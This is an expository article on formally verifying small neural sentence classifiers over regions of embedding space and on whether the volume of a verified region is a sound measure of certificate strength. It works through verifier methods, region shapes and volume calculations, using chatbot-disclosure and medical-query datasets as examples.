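# Verified volume in embedding space as a measure of text classifier robustness

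## What it means to certify a sentence classifier over a region

A text classifier is a program that sorts sentences into classes, for instance into medical questions and everything else. It is robust if its answer stays the same when someone misspells a word or rephrases the question. Developers mostly estimate robustness by testing altered sentences and counting the mistakes. Formal verification is stricter because it proves mathematically that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in some region of the vector space into which another program has mapped the sentences. Researchers use the volume of the regions they can verify to measure how strong the certification is. How useful this measure is depends first on what the proof covers.

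*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from recent legislative proposals, in which a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Users may write "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", or ask in endless other ways, many of them with typing errors. To comply with such a law, a component of the chatbot would in theory have to recognise the question every time, but the developer can collect a few thousand examples at most.

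### Sentences as points

The component has two parts. The first is an embedding E, a function that maps a sentence to a vector of m numbers. The set of all such vectors is the embedding space. In current practice, E is a transformer, a neural network that weighs the words of a sentence against one another, trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Some versions of Sentence-BERT, a widely used family of such models, output 384 numbers per sentence. The second part is the classifier N, a much smaller neural network that takes the vector and returns one number for each class, and the highest number determines the answer. The developer trains N on embedded sentences whose classes are known, without changing E. For a sentence s, the system computes N(E(s)).

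Researchers imitate the variety of real users by perturbing sentences, that is, by changing them in ways that should keep the meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, the preprint of the same paper, work at three levels:

- At the character level a program inserts, deletes, replaces, swaps or repeats a letter inside a word. "Are you a robot?" becomes "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a rboot?".
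- At the word level it deletes or repeats a word, changes the word order, alters the tense or number of a verb, or adds a negation, which gives "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?".
- At the sentence level a language model rewrites the whole. The two in use are Polyjuice, a generator built on GPT-2, and Vicuna, an open chatbot model that receives the request to rephrase a sentence five times.

Rephrasing a sentence can change its meaning. The same researchers did not apply negation to medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" is a different complaint from the original. One of their sample rephrasings changes "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?", which is a slightly different question.

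Suppose the developer generates ten thousand variants and the system classifies every one correctly. If the variants resemble what users will type, that is good statistical evidence. It proves nothing about the next sentence, because a neural network can behave well at every tested point and badly in between. The building block of most of the networks in question is the ReLU, the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them are enough for an example with a single input x:

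score(x) = 1 − 200 · [ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)]

The score is 1 at the eleven points x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, but −1 at x = 0.51. If a positive score means the right class, someone who tests only those eleven points will find no errors. A finer grid would catch this dip but miss a narrower one, and in 384 dimensions any fine grid has too many points to test.

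Classifiers that do well on test sentences can still fail verification, as an early attempt on the chatbot question showed. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers that reached about 95 to 96% accuracy on test sentences and correctly classified every positive sentence inside the boxes the researchers had drawn in the embedding space. Their verifier could not prove that the classifiers were correct throughout any of these boxes. The experiment did not establish whether the boxes contained misclassified points or the verifier was too weak to find a proof.

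### The certificate

A certificate deals with a region where a test deals with a point. Let S be the region, a set of points in the embedding space, and let c be the class that all of them ought to get. The certificate is the statement

for every x in S, N assigns class c to x.

The usual way to check this is through the margin, as in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026). The margin at x is the network's output for class c minus its highest output for any other class. The certificate holds exactly when the smallest margin over S is above zero. With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two outputs, and its sign decides the class.

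This property is a substitute for the one the developer wants, which is that the classifier recognises the question whether one is a robot. Nobody can define that mathematically, and Albarghouthi (2021) makes the general point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people use neural networks for tasks they cannot define in this way. The developer can instead define a region and a class. The region is usually a hyper-rectangle, a box given by a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. A special case is the ε-cube, which is centred on one embedded sentence and extends ε in both directions along every axis. Choosing a box that suits a sentence is a separate problem, and the certificate does not depend on the method used.

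The certificate means that the system gives class c to any sentence that E maps into S, even one nobody has written before. If S is a box, checking whether a sentence's embedding lies in it takes two comparisons per coordinate.

However, the proof does not cover E. If E maps a new phrasing of the robot question to a point outside S, the certificate does not apply to it, and N may assign it any class. If E maps an unrelated sentence into S, the proof guarantees that N will misclassify it as c. Replacing E with a newer model leaves the certificate true of N, but the sentences now map to different points, and the old boxes no longer correspond to them.

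These limits stem from what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences. In computer vision, where most verification methods come from, a small change to an image's pixel values gives another image, so every point near an image is a possible input. Sentences are discrete, so most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence, and one cannot run E backwards to find out which sentences a region contains. The researchers also use the term more broadly, for cases in which E puts sentences with different meanings close together. Both problems matter for volume, since a large region can contain hardly any sentences, or some of the wrong class.

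The network that a verifier analyses can also differ from the network that runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways this can happen. Developers export a trained model to another file format before verification, and the export can change the model's behaviour. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. If there is an error in preprocessing or padding, a certificate can be valid for a computation that the running system never performs.

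### A box checked by hand

For a linear score, the proof takes one line. In this example, the embedding space has two coordinates, and the classifier assigns the intended class wherever the score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The region is the box where x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.3.

The score falls when x₁ falls and when x₂ rises, so its lowest value in the box is at the corner with the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂. That corner is (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 2 · 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. This is above zero, so all of the infinitely many points in the box have the intended class, and the box is a verified region. If the lower bound on x₁ is reduced from 0.2 to 0.1, the worst corner moves to (0.1, 0.3), where the score is 2 · 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The certificate then fails, because this corner is a counterexample, a point in the region with the wrong class. The box can be verified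 exactly when the lower bound on x₁ is above 0.15.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let the score be w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, and let the box allow each coordinate xⱼ to range from lⱼ to uⱼ. Each term can take its own worst value without regard to the others, so

lowest score in the box = b + the sum over all j of min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ).

The formula uses the lower bound of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper bound of each coordinate with a negative weight. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, but the formula finds the worst one with only 30 comparisons.

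The lowest score can also be computed from the centre of the box. It equals the score at the centre minus the sum of |wⱼ| · rⱼ, where rⱼ is half the width of the box along axis j. In the example, the centre is (0.4, 0.1), its score is 0.7, and both half-widths are 0.2, so the box is an ε-cube with ε = 0.2. The formula gives 0.7 − (2 · 0.2 + 1 · 0.2) = 0.1, as before. For a linear score, a box can be certified only if the sum does not exceed the score at the centre, and widening the box along an axis increases the sum in proportion to the size of the weight on that axis.

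### How verifiers find a proof

If the network contains ReLUs, checking the corners of the region is no longer enough to certify it. For example, the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1 is 0.9 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but −0.1 in the middle. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a certificate, therefore has to account for the inside of the region too. Modern verifiers combine several techniques to do this.

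**Interval bounds** are the simplest. The verifier uses the range of each input coordinate to compute a range for each neuron in the first layer, with the worst-corner formula giving the minimum and its reverse giving the maximum. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). The verifier then uses these ranges as the box for the next layer and repeats the steps until it reaches the output. If the lower end of the final range is above zero, the certificate holds.

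Interval bounds are fast to compute but often far too pessimistic. Consider the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 with x between 0 and 1. The two ReLUs cancel, so the score is always 0.1. Interval bounds give each ReLU the range from 0 to 1 and ignore that both depend on the same x. The difference then seems to range from −1 to 1, and the score from −0.9 to 1.1. Since the lower bound is negative, the verifier cannot prove that the score is positive. Trained networks are prone to the same error because they contain many neurons that depend on the same inputs in similar ways. Troxell and colleagues deliberately build networks from paired ReLUs whose difference can never be negative, but a verifier that treats the two as independent may still compute a negative lower bound. The error also grows from layer to layer. Casadio and colleagues report that interval bounds cannot certify anything of interest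 for networks of more than about ten layers.

**Linear relaxation** gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in the inputs, rather than a pair of numbers, so it keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, x is never negative, so both ReLUs equal x and the verifier computes x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, which completes the proof.

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive over the region. Its graph then has a bend, so no single straight line describes it. If the region in the example is widened to x between −1 and 1, the verifier encloses each ReLU between two lines. The upper line, (x + 1)/2, joins the end points of the graph. The lower line is αx, where the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting the upper line of the second ReLU from the lower line of the first gives a lower bound for their difference,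 αx − (x + 1)/2. With α = 0 or α = 1, this falls to −1 at one end of the region, so the bound on the score is −0.9, no better than with intervals. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel, so the difference is at least −0.5 and the score at least −0.4, which is an improvement but still not a proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN automates this kind of choice by adjusting its bounds with gradient ascent, the procedure of repeated small improvements that developers also use to train networks.

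**Branch and bound** handles the problems that the relaxation leaves undecided. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In the example, the first case covers x from 0 to 1, where both ReLUs equal x, and the second covers x from −1 to 0, where both equal 0. The score is 0.1 in each case, so the certificate holds on the whole region. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again. A network with k unstable neurons may need as many as 2ᵏ cases. In practice, good bounds settle most of them early, so the verifier's speed depends heavily on the quality of the relaxation.

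**SMT solving** (satisfiability modulo theories) represents the network as a system of logical constraints. A ReLU with input t and output y becomes the constraint that either t ≥ 0 and y = t, or t ≤ 0 and y = 0. To prove that the score is positive throughout the region, the solver adds the region's bounds and the constraint that the score is zero or less, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the result is "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the certificate holds. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, builds on Reluplex, an algorithm that extends the simplex method for linear inequalities to networks with ReLUs.

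A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation on their own are sound but incomplete, because a negative lower bound may come from either a real error of the network or a loose calculation. SMT solving is complete for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs, and branch and bound can be too, depending on how it settles individual cases.

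In practice, everyone who runs a verifier sets a timeout, after which the attempt ends without an answer. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Experiments on text usually record less detail. Casadio and colleagues count 1 for a region if the verifier proves it and 0 otherwise, and they call the percentage of proved regions verifiability. A zero may mean that the network fails somewhere in the region, that the bound is too loose or that the verifier ran out of time, so it doesn't establish that the classifier is wrong there.

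A program that implements a sound verification algorithm may still be unsound. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on networks whose robustness they had already established mathematically. Several tools reported violations that did not exist, many of them because of rounding tolerances in cases very close to the limit. One popular verifier also had a bug, since fixed by its developers, that made it declare networks robust when they were not, which is the worse error for certification. These findings don't discredit certificates in general, but they suggest caution with proofs that hold by a very small margin, which are common wherever researchers enlarge a region until the verifier can no longer certify it.

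### Why the small classifier and not the transformer

The embedding E is itself a neural network, a transformer, so a verifier could in principle analyse it together with the classifier, and the guarantee would then cover E too. Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this would be ideal but that transformers, with hundreds of millions of parameters, were too large. By contrast, the classifiers in safeNLP, a benchmark that members of the same group built for the competition, have 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 30 · 128 + 128 + 128 · 2 + 2 = 4,226 parameters.

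Transformers are hard to verify partly because of their size, and partly because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A product is harder to enclose than a ReLU. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address this problem in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Suppose q and k each range from −1 to 1. The plane q − k + 1 is never below the product qk and equals it at some corners, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 where the true product is −1. A second plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner but just as loose at q = −1, k = 1. The smaller of the two values is a better bound than either plane alone, but it is not itself a plane, and following every combination through the layers would take exponentially growing time. Liu, Zhang and Zhao instead express the smaller value with a ReLU, then relax that ReLU by known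 methods. They tested this on ten transformer models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of a standard language model. On most tasks it was more precise than the previous best method. They still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

Other work from 2026 supports that judgement. The competition includes a benchmark of two image transformers with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one type of normalisation because the original models would have been too hard to verify. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel vary. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the kind of operation and the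 size of the region. In tests by Troxell and colleagues, the verifiers Marabou and nnenum could not process any of the attention networks.

Researchers have so far changed the task to make proofs possible at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a version of GPT-2 in which a small symbolic program replaces one selected mechanism. Its proofs cover a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out what it would take to carry certificates through the layers of GPT-2 or a very small BERT model. The softmax function in the attention layers, the normalisation and the activation functions each add some looseness to the certificates.

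Randomised smoothing is the one way to certify large transformers. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, then takes a majority vote. Casadio and colleagues note that it works for models as large as BERT and Alpaca, but the guarantee holds only with a certain probability and applies to the voting system, not the original network.

A full proof for the transformer would only move the embedding gap one step earlier in the system, to the word vectors. Verifiers need a continuous region to start from, and for a transformer that is normally a region around the vectors of the individual words. Most points between those vectors correspond to no word.

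So most of the work that measures verified regions of whole sentences fixes E and verifies N. This target is modest but useful, since a verified classifier can screen the messages going into a larger system. Verifying only N also makes complete verifiers feasible. Casadio and colleagues use Marabou and α,β-CROWN, along with two relaxation-based tools, ERAN and CORA, and they say theirs is the first use of a complete SMT-based verifier on text.

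### Two datasets

Most volume measurements in this field come from two sentence datasets. Casadio and colleagues chose them because earlier work had relied mainly on film reviews and similar material, where a misclassification does little harm.

The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 English sentences around the question "Are you a robot?", drawn from a template grammar, crowd workers and existing collections. In 2,720 of them the user clearly asks the question, as in "are you a chatbot", and the system should disclose what it is. Another 3,400 are negative, though they often use similar words, as in "is that the same thing as a robot?". The remaining 680 are ambiguous, such as "are you a man or a woman?". The researchers merged the ambiguous sentences with the positive ones because they preferred an unnecessary disclosure to a missed one, so each class has 3,400 sentences. A certificate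 for the positive class therefore guarantees that the system will treat a sentence as a reason to disclose, which is slightly broader than recognising the question because the class includes ambiguous sentences.

The Medical safety dataset has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical and 1,500 not. Its makers collected questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and experts and crowd workers labelled the medical ones for relevance and risk. Because there are few serious and critical cases, the researchers merged all risk levels into one positive class. The classifier only has to tell whether a query is medical, so that a chatbot can avoid giving advice it should not give. The medical queries cover many kinds of complaint, whereas the robot questions ask nearly the same thing in different words, so a box that encloses the medical class has to contain a wider range of meanings.

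The safeNLP benchmark draws on both. Its designers perturbed each positive sentence at all three levels and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. They then picked 1,080 boxes at random. A verifier has 20 seconds per box to prove that the classifier assigns the positive class throughout. The total is six hours, the most the competition allows for one benchmark.

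## Shapes of region and how their volume is computed

Most verification studies use boxes, as the safeNLP benchmark does, although a box fits loosely around a handful of embedded sentences. Other shapes follow the points more closely, but they are harder to construct, fewer verifiers support them, and their volume can be difficult to compute or zero.

### Five shapes

Every side of an ε-cube has length 2ε, so its volume in m dimensions is (2ε)ᵐ. For a hyper-rectangle with bounds lⱼ and uⱼ, the volume is the product of the sides:

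V = (u₁ − l₁) · (u₂ − l₂) · … · (uₘ − lₘ).

The box checked by hand above has two sides of 0.4, which gives an area of 0.16.

Many papers speak of an "ε-ball" where they mean a cube. Casadio and colleagues explain the usage: an ε-ball contains all points within distance ε of the centre, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. If the distance between two points is their largest difference in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), the ball is a cube. With ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ₂ norm) it is round, and a Euclidean ball of radius r has the volume

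V = π^(m/2) · rᵐ / Γ(m/2 + 1).

The function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even m the denominator is (m/2)!. The formula gives πr², the area of a circle, when m = 2.

The two meanings of "ε-ball", a round ball and a cube, have similar volumes in low dimensions and very different volumes in high ones. A round ball fills 79% of its enclosing square in two dimensions, 52% of its enclosing cube in three and 0.25% in ten. In 30 dimensions it fills only about 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube, because most of a cube's volume is towards its corners. Each corner is √30 · ε, or about 5.5ε, from the centre, while the round ball extends only ε in every direction. If a paper reports ε without the norm, the volume of a 30-dimensional region is therefore uncertain by almost 14 orders of magnitude.

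A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators. It consists of all points c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ where each λ lies between −1 and 1. With one generator along each axis this is a box, and slanted generators produce shapes with the corners cut off. In m dimensions, the volume is 2ᵐ times the sum of the absolute values of the determinants of all choices of m generators. For example, the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane form three pairs, each with a determinant of size 1, so the area is 4 · 3 = 12. The smallest box around this hexagon has an area of 16. The formula becomes impractical when there are many generators, because 60 generators in 30 dimensions already allow about 10¹⁷ choices.

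The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the given points. The hull's volume has no product formula, so one has to cut the hull into simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) and add up their volumes. A simplex with corners v₀, …, vₘ has volume |det(v₁ − v₀, …, vₘ − v₀)| / m!.

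### What the shapes cost and which verifiers accept them

Casadio and colleagues would prefer the convex hull because it follows the sentences most closely, but they rule it out because it takes too long to construct. The construction time grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For the 3,400 positive sentences of the robot dataset in 30 dimensions, p^(m/2) is 3,400¹⁵, or about 10⁵³. Faster algorithms approximate the hull from the inside, but the resulting regions are so small that they contain almost no embedded sentences. A zonotope with p generators takes time proportional to m · p, and a box takes time proportional to m once its bounds are known.

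Every verifier accepts boxes. Complete verifiers could in theory support zonotopes too, but according to Casadio and colleagues the leading ones do not, so the researchers used the incomplete verifier CORA to compare zonotopes with boxes. They decided against ellipsoids, which generalise the ball as boxes generalise the cube, because boxes take less computation.

The numbers λ₁, …, λₚ range over a box, and a linear map turns them into the points of the zonotope. A developer can therefore get around the restriction on zonotopes by adding this map to the classifier as an extra first layer, so that the verifier works on the box of λ values instead. However, the resulting network has p inputs, and p may be much larger than m.

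### Geometric and semantic regions

After the shape is chosen, the next choice is which points it should enclose. A geometric region depends only on positions in the embedding space. Examples are the ε-cube around a sentence and a box around all positive sentences. A semantic region encloses the embeddings of a sentence and its generated variants.

Casadio and colleagues build each semantic region as a box around a set of embedded sentences. The box extends from the smallest to the largest value in each dimension. Three sentences embedded at (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.3), for instance, give a box from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first dimension and from −0.1 to 0.3 in the second. One box in the study is built from the sentence "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six variants, each produced by a word-level change. Repeating this for every positive sentence in the robot dataset gives 3,400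 boxes.

A semantic box is wide along the axes where the variants differ and narrow along those where they agree, whereas an ε-cube has the same width along every axis. The size of a semantic box also depends on the number of variants, because adding one can enlarge the box but never shrink it. In the example, a fourth point at (0.4, 0.2) leaves the box unchanged, while one at (0.7, 0.1) raises its area from 0.16 to 0.20. Casadio and colleagues use six word-level variants per sentence in one experiment and 16 variants of mixed types in another, so a difference in volume between the two sets of boxes may partly reflect the number of variants.

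### Rotating the data

The axes of a learned embedding have no particular meaning, so there is no reason to expect sentences to spread out along them. If the points lie along a diagonal, a box around them with sides parallel to the axes is mostly empty.

The smallest upright box around the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) runs from −2 to 2 on both axes and has an area of 16. Rotating the coordinate system by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. The two outer points then have u = ±2.83 and v = 0, and the two inner points have u = 0 and v = ±0.71. The smallest box in these coordinates measures 5.66 by 1.41, so its area is 8, half that of the upright box. The convex hull of the points is a rhombus with an area of 4, so half of the rotated box still lies outside the hull.

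The reductions multiply across pairs of coordinates. If 30 coordinates form 15 pairs like the one in this example, rotation reduces the volume by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

Casadio and colleagues find the rotation by singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix X of embedded sentences as a product X = UΣV*. The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first is the direction along which the sentences' squared coordinates have the largest sum, and each later column maximizes this sum among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the example, the first column is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying X by V gives the coordinates of the sentences along these directions. This rotates the data rather than the box, so the box stays upright in the new coordinates, which is the form that verifiers accept. The classifier takes the rotated vectors as input.

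The researchers aim for the tightest possible box, but rotating the data by singular value decomposition does not guarantee it. The decomposition takes all the points into account, while the size of a box depends only on the outermost ones. Suppose there are four points at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square and two more at (0.9, 0.9) and (−0.9, −0.9). The upright box has an area of 4. The two extra points make the diagonal the direction of greatest spread, so the rotated box has an area of 8. Rotation probably helps on most real data, but measuring how much it reduces the volume requires computing the volume with and without it.

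Rotating an ε-cube does not change its volume, since all its sides have length 2ε in any coordinate system. It does change which points the cube covers, because the corners move.

### Shrinking and clustering

A box around many sentences of one class may also contain sentences of another class. Verifying the box would then be pointless, or impossible if the classifier gets those sentences right. Casadio and colleagues shrink the box to exclude them. For each unwanted sentence inside the box, the program finds the nearer of the two faces on each axis and counts how many wanted sentences would fall outside if that face moved inwards just past the unwanted one. It then moves the face that would exclude the fewest wanted sentences.

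Suppose the wanted sentences are at (0, 2), (1, 8), (4, 0), (6, 5), (8, 10) and (10, 4), so the box runs from 0 to 10 on both axes, and an unwanted sentence is at (9, 3). On the first axis, the nearer face is at 10, and moving it to just below 9 would lose one wanted sentence, (10, 4). On the second axis, the nearer face is at 0, and moving it to just above 3 would lose two, (0, 2) and (4, 0). The program moves the face on the first axis because that loses fewer wanted sentences, and the area falls from 100 to 90. A new box drawn around the five remaining sentences would have an area of 80, so a shrunk box may not be the smallest one that holds its contents.

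Casadio and colleagues note that because their procedure moves one face by the least possible amount, variants of the unwanted sentence can remain inside the box. If the classifier labels those variants correctly, no verifier can prove the box. The margin may also be too small. They place the new face e⁻¹⁰⁰ beyond the unwanted sentence, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding so small a number to a coordinate of, say, 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The sentence would then lie exactly on the face and, by their definition, still belong to the box, unless the program treats the boundary separately.

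Clustering removes far more volume. It uses k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The program then draws one box around each cluster. If the points in a 10-by-10 square form two groups in opposite corners, each within a 1-by-1 square, a single box has an area of 100, while two boxes have a total area of 2. In 30 dimensions, a box that is a tenth as wide on every axis has 10⁻³⁰ of the original volume. Casadio and colleagues divided the positive sentences into 50, 100, 200 or 250 clusters. They found that clustering often keeps out unwanted sentences but cannot guarantee it, so they combined it with shrinking.

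### What thirty dimensions do to the numbers

These experiments use 30 dimensions, so an ε-cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. Reducing ε to 0.005 makes the sides ten times shorter, at 0.01, and the volume 30 orders of magnitude smaller, at 10⁻⁶⁰.

Such numbers can make a small improvement look dramatic. In 30 dimensions, making every side 17% longer makes the volume about 100 times larger, and making every side 2.3% longer doubles it.

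Two other forms of the volume are easier to read than V. The log-volume is log₁₀ V, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the sides. The mean side length is V^(1/m), the geometric mean of the sides, which is the side of a cube with the same volume. The table gives all three for a few regions in 30 dimensions.

| Region | Volume | Log-volume | Mean side length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | −30 | 0.100 |
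| Same cube with one side halved | 5 · 10⁻³¹ | −30.3 | 0.098 |
| Cube, ε = 0.055 | 1.7 · 10⁻²⁹ | −28.8 | 0.110 |
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | −60 | 0.010 |
| Euclidean ball, radius 0.05 | 2 · 10⁻⁴⁴ | −43.7 | 0.035 |
| Box with 15 sides of 1 and 15 of 0.01 | 10⁻³⁰ | −30 | 0.100 |

None of the three forms shows how far a certificate reaches in a particular direction; that requires the individual side lengths. The box in the last row has the same volume as the first cube, but it is a hundred times narrower along half of its axes than along the others.

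A few very large boxes can dominate an average volume. If 99 boxes have a volume of 10⁻³⁰ and one has 10⁻²⁴, the average is about 10⁻²⁶, ten thousand times the volume of a typical box. The average base-10 log-volume is −29.94, which describes the set much better. Casadio and colleagues report average volumes, so their figures may be skewed in this way.

Adding the logarithms of the side lengths also avoids a computing error that can occur when multiplying the lengths themselves. In the 384 dimensions of the original Sentence-BERT vectors, a cube with ε = 0.05 has a volume of 10⁻³⁸⁴. This is smaller than any positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic, so a program that multiplies the side lengths will return zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, even 10⁻⁶⁰ becomes zero.

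### Flat boxes

A box has volume zero if any of its sides has length zero. This can easily happen to a box around a single sentence and its variants. For example, the upright box around the points (0, 0) and (2, 1) has an area of 2, but rotating the coordinates to align with the line through both points reduces the box to a segment of length √5 with no width. Similarly, seven points span at most six dimensions. If a program computed a separate rotation for each sentence and its six variants, every box would have volume zero. At least 24 of its 30 sides would have length zero if the program first moved the mean of the seven points to the origin, and at least 23 if it did not.

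The reported volumes are not zero because of the order in which the program builds the regions. As Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) describe in *ANTONIO*, the program first embeds the sentences and rotates the data. It then reduces the number of dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and finally draws one box per sentence. All the boxes therefore share one coordinate system, which they must for a single classifier to handle them all. The description doesn't specify whether the rotation is determined by the original sentences alone or by the variants as well, or whether it uses one class or both. A different choice would change the volume of every semantic box, so anyone reproducing the figures has to settle this first.

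In shared coordinates, the seven points still lie in a slice of at most six dimensions, but the slice is usually tilted against the axes, so the box around the points has some width on all 30. The box is flat only if all seven points have exactly the same value on some coordinate. This happens when a change to the sentence has no effect on its embedding. Casadio and colleagues leave out changes between upper and lower case because these don't change the embedding, so a box around a sentence and its case variants would be a single point.

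In 30 dimensions, a convex hull needs at least 31 points to have positive volume, so the hull of seven points has zero volume in any coordinate system. Since the hull is the shape that fits the variants best, all of a semantic box's volume lies outside it. One semantic box may be larger than another because its variants are more diverse, or only because they are oriented differently relative to the axes.

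Flat boxes also can't be included in an average of log volumes, because their volume is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The simplest remedy is to report their number separately. One could instead pad every box by a small amount in each dimension, but the result depends heavily on that amount. If a box has zero width in 24 dimensions, a tenfold change in the padding changes its volume by 24 orders of magnitude.

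### Overlapping boxes

The total volume of a set of regions can mean the sum of their volumes or the volume of their union, which counts each point once. These differ if the regions overlap. For example, if two unit squares are offset by 0.5 along both axes, their areas sum to 2, but their union has area 1.75 because they share a square of area 0.25.

In 30 dimensions, boxes have to be very close together to share much of their volume. Two equal cubes offset by a tenth of their side length on every axis share 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of their volume. If the offset is a hundredth, they share 74%. Substantial overlap therefore comes mainly from near-duplicate sentences, which are likely when a template grammar produced much of the dataset, and from small boxes inside larger ones.

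Casadio and colleagues calculate the total volume of their ε-cubes by adding up the volumes of the individual cubes. For the robot dataset with ε = 0.05, the total is 2.89 · 10⁻²⁷, exactly 2,890 times the volume of one cube. They list 3,400 such cubes, and 2,890 is 85% of that, so the total probably covers only the training part of the dataset. Their measure of generalisability uses the union of the boxes instead, so a sentence that falls into two boxes counts once.

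The sum of the boxes' volumes can exceed the volume of their union by at most a factor equal to the number of boxes, which happens when all the boxes coincide. For 2,890 boxes, that factor is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a difference of 30% in mean side length. This is small compared with the gap between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, but large enough to reverse a close comparison between two sets of boxes.

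Computing the volume of the union exactly is laborious, because we have to subtract the overlaps of all pairs, add back those of all triples, and so on. Random sampling gives a good estimate. For each draw, we pick a box with probability proportional to its volume, pick a random point in it, and count the number n of boxes that contain the point. The average of 1/n over many draws, multiplied by the sum of the box volumes, approaches the volume of the union. For the two squares, a quarter of the draws land in the shared part, where 1/n is 0.5. The average is therefore 0.875, which gives a volume of 0.875 · 2 = 1.75.

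## Why a larger verified region counts as a stronger certificate

Being able to compute a region's volume does not make volume a measure of strength. The argument for using it as one has four steps:

1. If region A lies inside region B and a verifier has proved both for the same class, the certificate for B implies the certificate for A.
2. Most verified regions do not lie inside one another, so inclusion cannot rank them.
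3. Volume can rank any two regions, and it agrees with inclusion wherever inclusion applies.
4. A larger verified volume therefore means a stronger certificate.

The first three steps hold with small qualifications, but step 4 does not follow from them. Other measures also rank any two regions and never rank a region below one it contains, yet they can order the same regions differently.

### From inclusion to volume

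If region A lies inside region B and the classifier assigns class c to every point of B, it also assigns c to every point of A. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) extend this idea to pairs of classifiers in *ANCER*, a paper on image classifiers. They call one certificate superior to another if both classifiers give the input the same class and the first region strictly contains the second. A proof about one classifier does not apply to the other, but a developer who picks the classifier whose region contains the other's still has a guarantee for every point the other certificate covers.

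The classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ also illustrates step 2. For a sentence at (0.4, 0.1), the score is 0.7, and a verifier can prove any box centred there whose half-widths r₁ and r₂ satisfy 2r₁ + r₂ < 0.7. Half-widths of 0.3 and 0.05 meet this condition, as do 0.1 and 0.45. Each box is wider than the other along one axis, so neither contains the other. Zheng (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, notes that this is normal: a classifier has only one robustness radius at a given point but can have many robust boxes there, and different search methods may find different ones.

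Inclusion becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose two boxes in 30 dimensions have the same centre, and a coin toss decides which is wider on each axis. One contains the other only if the same box is wider on all 30 axes, which has a probability of 2/2³⁰, or about one in 540 million. The widths of real boxes are correlated, which makes inclusion more likely, but boxes around different sentences also have different centres, which makes it less likely.

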